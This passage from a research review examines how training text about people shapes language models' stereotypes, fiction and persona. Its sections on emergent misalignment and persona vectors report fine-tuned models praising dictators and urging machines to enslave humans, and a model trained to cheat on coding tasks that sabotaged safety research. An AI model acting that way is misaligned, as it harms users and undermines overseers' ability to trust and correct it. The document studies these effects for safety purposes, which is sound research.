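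Wang and colleagues attribute this to how people write. A blind man who blogs about immigration seldom mentions that he is blind, whereas someone writing about blind people has to use the word. The label therefore tends to lead the model to outsiders' descriptions. Because personal blogs are common in web text, a model's training data may contain many varied descriptions people give of themselves that a group label does not elicit. In support of this, replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of real group members, though differences remained.

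Their second criticism is flattening, which means that a model's answers vary less when it answers as a member of a group than real members' answers do. They attribute this to the training loss, which they say rewards the most likely text. The detective example suggests that this explanation is incomplete, since the loss is lowest when the model gives minority cases probabilities that match their share of the data. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening but did not remove it, so sampling settings were at most part of the cause.

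All these experiments used models from 2023, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current systems. Anyone can still apply the same measures to a new model.

### Characters in model-written fiction

A short story gives a model more space to develop a character than a 30-word biography does. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 200 recent short stories from a Reddit forum and derived a writing prompt from each. Seven open models wrote three stories per prompt and GPT-4o mini wrote one, for a total of 4,400. A Llama model then classified each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as natural versus stylized and complex versus simple.

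The models' protagonists were more often stylized than human-written ones, meaning idealised, exaggerated or conventional. They also changed more over the story, and their stories more often settled every question about them, while most human-written protagonists ended with something unresolved. Most protagonists in both sets counted as complex, a label that covers conflicting traits and motives. Larger and smaller models wrote similar characters, except that the smaller ones wrote about 10 percent more stylized protagonists.

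The finding on complexity is weaker than it looks. When Brei and colleagues checked their classifier against human readers on 100 stories, it scored only 62 out of 100 for complexity, on a measure that weights both labels equally. It labeled 50 percent of the protagonists as stylized, while the readers labeled 72 percent that way. If it makes such mistakes more often with one kind of story than the other, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. The language models studied were also small or fairly old, and none was among the leading systems of 2026.

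For *Tales of Morality* (Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 456 short stories about 59 photographs with moral content, and GPT-4o wrote the same number. For one photograph, a participant wrote about Frank, who hurries to vote for the board of his moose lodge and finds only three other ballots, probably from the board members. GPT-4o wrote about a town gathered on election day, where a widower votes hoping for the unity his late wife wanted. Frank is distinctive and slightly ridiculous, while the widower could appear in almost any story about voting.

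Across the collection, GPT-4o's stories had more positive and less negative emotion than the human ones. The moral vocabulary in GPT-4o's stories concentrated on care, while people's stories drew more evenly on all five moral concerns that Yu and colleagues studied. The emphasis on care persisted even when the prompt told the model to give care a weight of zero. This result concerns words associated with care and harm, so it doesn't establish that the model treated its characters more kindly.

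Rezapour and colleagues also report that the model's stories lacked a climax and an emotional resolution. They counted words that signal uncertainty and conflict through the length of each story. In human stories those words peaked past the middle and then declined, while in GPT-4o's they rose steadily to the end. The finding that models tie up loose ends came from a different measure, whether the protagonist's fate was settled. Both findings can be true, because a story can settle its protagonist's fate in the last paragraph without having put the protagonist in much difficulty.

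None of these studies counted characters' faults, so they do not show whether model-written characters have fewer. Stylization is a related measure, but it covers both idealised saints and exaggerated villains. Positive emotion isn't a substitute either, because a cheerful story can have a dishonest hero. A suitable questionnaire may already exist. *Probing Narrative Morals* (2025) introduced one about what characters do and which moral concerns their conduct supports, checked it against human judgements and applied it to 2,697 folktales from 55 countries. Researchers could use it to compare matched human and model stories, adding a question about whether the narrator condemns, excuses or merely reports a character's faults.

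### Data, post-training or sampling?

Low temperature alone cannot explain why texts about one group are more alike than texts about another, since Lee and colleagues used the same settings for every group. But it can magnify an existing difference. If a trait appears in 60 percent of portrayals of one group and 50 percent of portrayals of another, a temperature of 0.2 raises the first figure to 88 percent and leaves the second at 50 percent. A slightly more uniform portrayal in the training text could therefore become far more uniform in the output.

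Lee and colleagues suggest two possible sources in the training data. It may contain fewer different texts about minorities, or those texts may repeat the same few traits. They present both as speculation and propose comparing two models that are identical except that one is trained on a corpus balanced by race or gender. Post-training may also contribute, if an assistant that learned to speak well of minorities learned only one safe way to do it. That would fit the interchangeable heroes who rise above prejudice.

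There is better evidence that post-training reduces variety in general. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that training on human preferences made a model's outputs much less diverse than training on example answers alone. Post-training can also change who appears in a story. Nina Beguš, a researcher at UC Berkeley, collected 250 stories by people and 80 by chatbots in which a human creates an artificial human and someone falls in love with it. Pohl reports for the university that a quarter of the stories from newer models had same-sex love interests, compared with 7 percent of the human stories. Beguš attributes this to developers' choices in aligning the models with certain values. Despite this wider range of identities, she found the chatbots' characters flat and their plots nearly identical.

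To separate the three causes for a particular group, researchers would need to compare what a base model and the assistant made from it write when given the same prompts at the same temperatures. If the base model already showed a gap between groups at a temperature of 1, that would suggest the gap came from the pretraining text.

### Would more varied examples help?

The best-known attempt to correct stereotypes through training data is counterfactual data augmentation. A program copies each sentence and swaps the words that mark a group, so the data contains both "the doctor finished his shift" and "the doctor finished her shift". The data then gives the model no statistical basis for connecting doctors with men.

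Swapping gendered words in the training data works for the association it targets. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested systems that decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." The systems scored about 21 points higher, out of 100, when the correct answer matched the stereotype for the occupation. Gender-swapped training data, combined with word embeddings corrected for gender bias, removed the gap on their test with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, used swapping in the pretraining of models like BERT and also weakened such associations without much loss of accuracy. But on broader tests, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2022) compared several debiasing methods,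 including swapping, and found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement was real.

These tests measure differences between groups, and swapping could remove every such difference without making the members of either group more varied. Suppose that 60 percent of male detectives and 20 percent of female detectives drink, in equal numbers of stories. After swapping, 40 percent of each sex drink. At a temperature of 0.2, the model then writes only about 12 percent of detectives of each sex as drinkers.

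Swapping might still help a group that appears in only a few kinds of story, because it would be written into copies of all the other group's stories. The copies are sometimes false or absurd, as when an article about the first woman to hold an office becomes one about the first man. A counter-stereotypical role can also become a type of its own, as the woman hacker did when Escouflaire (2026), in *CroCoSyn*, had two small models write 25,920 film synopses. In the action films, the hackers were more often women, contrary to the usual picture of hackers, and the mercenaries were more often men.

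For people like Neil, the brother in the first section's example, there is no obvious word to swap. Replacing "addict" with "teacher" in a police log produces nonsense, and it adds no information about addicts to the training data. Developers would have to find or write many accounts of people who relapse. Some of these people would steal and others wouldn't, some would recover, and the label "addict" would predict little else about them. To learn whether this worked, developers would need to measure how much the model's portrayals of such people vary, as well as whether the average portrayal had become kinder.

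## How does a model come to act like the characters it has read?

The experiments so far mostly looked at how models describe and judge other people. But an assistant also speaks as a character. If training builds that character from characters in the pretraining text, the people in that text could affect how the assistant treats its users as well as what it thinks of others.

### The persona selection model

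Anthropic calls its version of this idea the persona selection model and credits several earlier writers with its substance. On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Developers then lay out a conversation as a script with parts for a user and an assistant, and the network continues the assistant's part. According to Anthropic, post-training refines the assistant character, roughly within the range that pretraining made available, rather than creating a new kind of speaker.

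The model's most useful claim concerns what a single training example does. Given a prompt x and an answer y, one can ask what sort of character would reply to x with y. Training on the pair should make the assistant more like that character in general, even on subjects that the example never mentions. Bayes' rule expresses this, with c standing for a character:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c).

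Suppose that a user asks for ordinary code and the training answer contains a security hole. The figures here are invented.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 1% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Careless programmer | 8% | 30% | 53% | 49.7% |
| Malicious programmer | 2% | 60% | 27% | 49.7% |

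After two examples, the programmer is as likely to be malicious as careless, and a malicious character would behave badly in conversations on any topic. If the user instead asks for insecure code to show to a class, all three programmers would supply it, so the answer doesn't help identify which one is speaking, and the probabilities stay at 90, 8 and 2 percent.

The same reasoning applies to traits with no moral content. Anthropic describes a model that learned to use old names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Someone who uses the old names is more likely to be living then.

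The table also suggests how unidealised cases might matter. In a real model, the figures in the table's first two columns would come from pretraining text. A single fault is strong evidence of bad character if people who do dishonest work in that text are nearly always villains in other respects, but much weaker evidence of how someone treats others if the text contains many people like Neil, who robs his sister and later nurses her. More unidealised cases should then make an assistant less likely to turn hostile after training on one narrow fault. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

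### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is an accidental discovery. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and argued that machines should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

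*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises how they scored answers and the rates they found. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of answers were misaligned. On 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

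Both rates are far lower than the table's figures would imply. By those figures, ten examples would make the malicious programmer 256 times as likely as the careless one, yet most answers were still not misaligned after 6,000 real examples. Perhaps most characters who write bad code are otherwise decent, or perhaps training does not work like updating probabilities over characters. Anthropic considers the claim that it literally works this way somewhat too strong for the evidence.

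In the control, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but had the user request it for a computer security course. The hostility largely disappeared, so the code itself cannot have caused it. The difference must lie in what the exchange implied about the person writing the answer. Anthropic found the same pattern after training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but stopped doing so when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating.

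This experiment comes closer than most to varying stance while holding content fixed. But its control changes the user's purpose, while a novelist and a moralist describing the same theft would differ in how the narrator views the thief. The experiment also compares an apparently harmful act with an innocent one and includes no one with mixed motives.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned about as much as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on weakening learned refusals.

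Another experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, and gave higher scores to wrong answers. This training included no text by a malicious author, only scores for the model's own answers, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, it sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". This fits the idea that the training drew on a character the model had already learned in pretraining.

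The misalignment score is only a rough measure of attitudes toward people. Of the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used, three are requests for opinions about humans and four come from someone vulnerable, such as a person who thinks she is pregnant and whose partner has vanished. Many others invite dangerous or illegal advice. One model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. That shows indifference to harm more clearly than hostility toward anyone. The behaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

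### Finding a character inside the network

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to learn what had changed inside GPT-4o. This second network rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of 2.1 million. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most. The team took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became misaligned. Ten features had strong effects.

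The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. So the characters behind emergent misalignment look more like stock villains and mocking columnists than like ordinary people who do wrong.

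The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose once bad examples made up a quarter of the health advice data or three-quarters of the code data.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took a shorter route at Anthropic in *Persona Vectors*. To find a direction for malice, they gave a model two opposite system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One told it to be evil and the other told it to be kind. The model answered the same questions under both, and the researchers computed

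v = mean activation over the evil answers − mean activation over the kind answers.

Yu and colleagues found their directions for moral concerns in much the same way, except that they contrasted what happened in a scenario rather than who was answering. Anthropic reports that the method also works for sycophancy and for a tendency to make things up. Adding a trait's vector to the activations brings out that trait. The same vector can also be used to detect the change when a prompt, a set of examples or further training has brought out the trait.

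A persona vector can be used to screen a dataset before anyone trains on it. For each prompt xᵢ with training answer yᵢ, the model writes its own answer zᵢ. With h for the average activation over an answer and v scaled to length one, the predicted shift is

ΔP = mean over i of [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, zᵢ)] · v.

Chen and colleagues found that datasets tended to change a model's character more when their answers scored further above the model's own answers on a vector for a trait such as malice. If one dataset's answers score 2.1 on the malice vector and the model's own answers score 0.4, the difference is 1.7. If the scores for a second dataset are 0.9 and 0.8, the difference is 0.1, so the first dataset should be more dangerous. The subtraction is needed because a question about murder may score high whatever the answer. A similar screen for pretraining text would need such a baseline, or it might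 reject a compassionate novel about a murderer along with a website that admires him.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested OpenAI's explanation on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent on Betley's eight questions. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3, a Google model, produced a 62 percent rate without harmful fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant had a clear effect of this kind, so a plausible label for a feature is poor evidence that it controls behaviour.

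They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the effective features. Many described villains or domination, many were sarcastic opinion pieces, and some were first-person accounts of abuse. Deleting everything that activated these features would therefore also remove victims' testimony, which is some of the text most likely to describe what cruelty does to people.

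Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on such documents, cleaned up and presented as answers to suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a run where nearly a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4 percent, and the answers stayed mostly coherent. In the same model, fine-tuning on questions and answers made from random documents produced a rate of 4.0 percent.

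The villainous content mattered, but it had little effect until it was presented as an assistant's reply. The machine-written phrasing may also have mattered, since the experiment did not separate it from the format. The experiment used fine-tuning and did not test what the same documents do among trillions of tokens in pretraining.

### Is "persona" an explanation or a label?

A sceptic can accept these measurements and still deny that a persona explains them. On this view, "persona" is a name for the fact that certain behaviours change together. Saying that a model praises dictators because it has taken on an evil persona adds nothing unless the persona lets us predict something that we couldn't predict from a list of the behaviours.

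Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose a different predictor of harmful answers, which is how close a prompt is to the harmful training data in the model's activations. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's activations for 822 ordinary user prompts and for the prompts in the harmful dataset. They then measured each user prompt's distance from the average of the harmful set as one minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse order.

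The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues computed it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and they report the layer of the network that gave the best result. But the original models showed almost no such correlation, so distance does reflect some of what the training changed.

One argument is that if fine-tuning had installed a general evil character, the model should resemble one that was simply instructed to be evil. In four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after training on insecure code and −0.08 under the instruction. But the correlation under the instruction varied widely, from −0.66 for Olmo 3.1, about the same as after fine-tuning, to +0.69 for Gemma 3. The comparison shows that fine-tuning and the instruction can have different effects, but not that they always do.

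Their other results make a single, universal evil direction unlikely. When they rewrote bad medical advice and strange aesthetic preferences as code, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by roughly half. They also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, whereas removing a shared direction should have lowered it.

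These findings are strong evidence against the idea that one villain takes over every conversation. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that training selects among characters, because a character can behave worse in some situations than in others. Distance also predicts only where harmful answers will appear. It does not explain why flawed code would lead to malice rather than just incompetence, as the persona account was meant to do.

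In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as harmful, but others behaved harmfully and identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The second group is a problem for the theory that models act like characters they have read, though a defender might count them as hypocrites, who are familiar characters too. If every combination of traits counts as some character, however, no result could contradict the theory. It becomes testable only if researchers say beforehand which traits should go together, for instance by estimating from pretraining text how often people who write bad code are also cruel.

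Nadaf tried to test the persona account directly on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. He contrasts it with a simpler account, in which adjustments that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. He had the unmodified model process each answer twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the answer's wording was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected only how the speaker had been described. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped far more than would be expected by chance.

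Removing this shared component from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the component to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 percent. This is good evidence that the component exists before the harmful training and that the training uses it. However, removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal may have blocked learning more generally.

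In his experiments, models trained on insecure code with a teaching purpose ended up giving misaligned answers more often than models trained on the same code without one, the reverse of the original finding. At the first training step, the code without a teaching purpose pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more. But after 375 steps, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers were misaligned in the models trained on that code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent in those trained on the teaching version. These are small rates from one 14-billion-parameter model, so they don't overturn the GPT-4o result, but they show that we can't assume a model will be sensitive to implied intent.

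Post-training also appears to affect more than what the assistant says. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model made the coin land on the puzzle's side 88 percent of the time and on the other side 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model favoured neither outcome. A preference that post-training gave the assistant had thus influenced an event in the user's message. If attitudes toward people spread in the same way, they could also affect how a model writes other characters.

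### Characters assigned in a prompt

A user can also choose the character directly by telling a model who it is. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned models identities, such as a physically disabled person or a religious person, and then gave them reasoning problems. The models often did worse with these identities, and sometimes declined to answer, saying that such a person could not do mathematics. The same models rejected the stereotype when asked about it directly. Those models are now several generations old, but the study showed that an assigned identity can change performance on tasks where it is irrelevant.

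*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether an assigned identity also changes how a model sees other people. The study used 6,050 short accounts of events that had made someone feel a particular emotion, such as receiving dozens of job rejections. A system prompt gave the model one identity, and the task gave the person in the account another. The model predicted how strongly that person had felt the emotion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The identities covered four racial or ethnic groups, 21 nationalities and five religions.

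For each pair of identities, Hou and colleagues averaged the predictions over all the events. They then subtracted the average for pairs from different groups from the average for pairs from the same group, and expressed the gap in standard deviations of the pair averages. A positive number means that the model predicted stronger feelings for members of its assigned group. With the simplest prompt, the gaps were:

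| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

Standard deviations can make a small difference look large, but the spread reported for the smaller Llama model lets us convert its gaps to points out of 100. They are about 27 points for race or ethnicity, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion. When the researchers named the emotion and retold the events in the third person, the gaps shrank to about 13, 17 and 22 points. In standard deviations they shrank proportionally less, to 1.62, 1.82 and 1.70, because the predictions as a whole had become less spread out. A prompt requiring strict adherence to the role raised the nationality gap to about 74 points.

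A gap of 74 points is hard to read as an estimate of how upset a stranger was. The model may have answered a different question, such as how much its character would care. The lowest prediction among the nationalities came when the smaller Llama model spoke as a person from Palestine about a person from Israel, which suggests that it was reproducing a conflict described in its training text. A model that does this has learned that members of some groups feel little for one another, and it responds accordingly when it plays one of them. This attitude belongs to the assigned character. The gap score does not show whether the ordinary assistant shares it, because the score excludes the trials in which the model had no particular identity.

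The larger Llama model showed much smaller gaps, and a slightly negative one for religion, so the training text alone probably does not determine the size of the gaps. Hou and colleagues did not vary the text or compare base models with assistants. They also did not ask the models to help the people in the accounts, so it is unclear whether a model that makes a low prediction for someone would also help them less.

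## Does text about human failings or cruelty make a model worse?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both cruel and kind text. One hypothesis is that the model therefore learns to imitate the cruelty, so developers should delete cruel text from the data. The opposing hypothesis is that a model needs such text to recognise cruelty, and that later training can't reliably steer it away from something it can't identify.

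Both can be true of the same model. A base model's overall chance of writing something abusive is roughly

P(abuse) = Σ P(source) · P(abuse | source),

summed over the kinds of writing it has learned to imitate. More text from an abusive forum raises that forum's share and so the total. But it also gives the model more practice at telling the forum's posts from other writing, and post-training may be able to use that. What matters is which effect is larger in the finished assistant.

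### Pretraining on 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4, a filtered web corpus, mixed with varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Every version received the same amount of C4, while the proportion of 4chan rose from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

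The amount of C4 was fixed, so a shortage of clean text can't explain any harm. But the total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as 4chan text was added, so models with more 4chan also had more training. When the researchers compared models after equal numbers of tokens, scores on a general-knowledge test changed little, from 31.2 percent without 4chan to 32.8 percent when it made up 20 percent of the data.

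The base models imitated their training data. Li and colleagues had them continue passages from ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 demographic groups, and sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. An automated rater scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. When 4chan text made up 10 percent of the training data, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

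Models trained on more 4chan data were also better at classifying statements as toxic or harmless. The researchers also trained probes on the activations of each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained on none. But the number of highly accurate heads grew too, and the steering method described below acts only on the most accurate ones.

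To see what the probes detected, Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic items for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model trained on both C4 and 4chan. The second list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". That model's direction therefore seems to mix insults with the names of groups that 4chan users insult, and steering away from it might also discourage ordinary mentions of those groups. The C4 model's list has a similar problem, since it includes "Gay".

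### Why more abuse might be easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|,

where each v is a direction of length one. Three features in a plane illustrate the idea. If their lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94.

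Steering subtracts αvᵢ from the activations, which changes the score on feature j by −α(vᵢ · vⱼ). In the first arrangement, removing one unit of toxicity would change another feature's score by up to half a unit. In the second, the change would be at most 0.17 units if toxicity were the isolated feature.

The researchers tested whether more data reduces entanglement in toy networks that represented 12 artificial sequences in four dimensions. When four of the sequences were rare, their directions were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data increased, their entanglement fell toward about 0.8, the level of the other sequences. No arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can bring every value below 0.43.

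Nobody can calculate this measure for toxicity in Olmo-1B without a list of the model's other features, so the evidence there is indirect. It comes from the probes and from how much steering degrades the model.

### What steering achieved

For each model, Li and colleagues chose 30 attention heads whose activations predicted toxicity well and shifted those activations away from toxicity while the model generated text. They tested three steering strengths and measured side effects by the model's loss on ordinary web text.

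| Training text and steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

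On ToxiGen, weak steering of the model trained with 10 percent 4chan data worked better than strong steering of the C4 model and did much less damage. The advantage on RealToxicityPrompts was modest. At a toxicity of about 20, the C4 model had a loss of 2.72 and the mixed model had a loss of 2.65. Ten percent was the best proportion. With more 4chan data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the C4 model's. The researchers don't expect the same figure to hold for other models.

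The losses fit the entanglement explanation less well. If toxicity were less entangled in the mixed model, the same steering should have disturbed that model's other features less. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. The typical correct token became 46 percent less likely in the mixed model and 24 percent less likely in the C4 model. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same nominal strength may be a larger push in a model whose activations vary more. Still, the experiment shows only that abuse was easier to suppress in the mixed model, and doesn't establish that less entanglement was the reason.

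The benefit also appeared with other methods, though its size varied. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, ToxiGen toxicity was 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the mixed model, whose data was 10 percent 4chan. After training on example answers alone, the figures were 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack to find prompts that draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests against the C4 model and 38.5 percent against the mixed model, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance.

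No one seems to have replicated or directly challenged this result. It therefore rests on two training runs for each data mixture, using models with about a billion parameters, which is weak support for a general policy on data.

The 4chan experiment is also weak evidence about how understanding portrayals of flawed people affect a model. 4chan's abuse expresses contempt, and an insult that reduces a man to his addiction is close to the opposite of an understanding portrayal. The experiment shows that training a model on contempt can help developers suppress contempt in it, but it doesn't show what effect a novel about a thief would have.

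Toxicity scores mostly reflect whether language is rude, threatening or insulting, so they don't measure sympathy either. The first section's police log about Neil and the cautionary tale that condemns him would probably both score near zero. An affectionate memoir by his sister might score high if she swore at him on every page.

### What filters remove besides abuse

The supposedly clean text gives another reason to doubt the 4chan result. C4's developers filtered it using a list of obscene and offensive words, which cannot distinguish someone using a slur from someone describing being called one. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports that Dodge and colleagues, who documented the corpus in 2021, found that the filtering was associated with a loss of words for groups vulnerable to discrimination.

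The C4 models had therefore probably been trained on less text than usual about some of the groups that appear in ToxiGen. Part of what the 4chan data added may just have been text that mentions these groups. An experimenter could test this by adding ordinary writing by and about the same groups to C4 and checking whether toxicity became as easy to remove as it did with the 4chan data.

Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, which found that filtering toxic text out of training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. This supports the hypothesis that models need some exposure to abuse to recognise it.

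These findings are several years old, and it is hard to say how far they apply to current models because developers now disclose less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on models released up to about the end of 2024. They found that, among the later reports, Google's on Gemma described its filtering only in general terms, while those on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention filtering for harm. Meta's team for Llama 3 flagged toxic text instead of removing it, and used the flags at a later stage.

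Stranisci and Hardmeier also applied seven filters to web pages collected in August 2024 and counted the mentions of different groups of people that each filter removed. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed by four of the filters. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
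|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, and Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. But the last two filters, which select for quality, removed far more text and removed mentions of men more often. Women account for 21.5 percent of the mentions before filtering. By the table's figures, the word list lowers this to about 21.2 percent, and the Reddit-based filter raises it to about 24.7 percent. Quality filters therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as toxicity filters for their effect on who appears in training data. The educational filter that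 Wettig and colleagues studied, for instance, removed most of the text about family and relationships.

The count covers only people prominent enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. It can't show whether filters remove accounts of private people, which would include most stories like Neil's. Vetter and colleagues' search gives some reason for concern, because the documents that activated harmful persona features included first-person accounts of abuse.

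### Keeping bad text but labelling it

A developer can also keep abusive text in the training data and label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict text given these markers, and at test time the researchers started it with the "good" marker. The model could still learn facts and vocabulary from bad sentences, but it learned to produce such sentences mainly after the "bad" marker.

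The models had only 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the markers. Deleting the worst documents also reduced toxicity effectively, but it lowered accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word, whereas training with the markers did not. Introducing the markers only for the last half or last tenth of training left more toxicity than using them throughout.

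This suggests that labels change a model's default behavior without removing its ability to be abusive. When another model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that drew out insults, the answers kept getting more toxic, although they stayed far less toxic than after ordinary pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training data and to score the results, so some of the improvement may reflect the classifier's biases. It also judged sentences one at a time, so its markers reflect the tone of each sentence rather than the stance of the whole text. It would mark a sentence "bad" if a patient narrator quoted a cruel remark in it, and would mark every sentence of a coldly polite condemnation "good".

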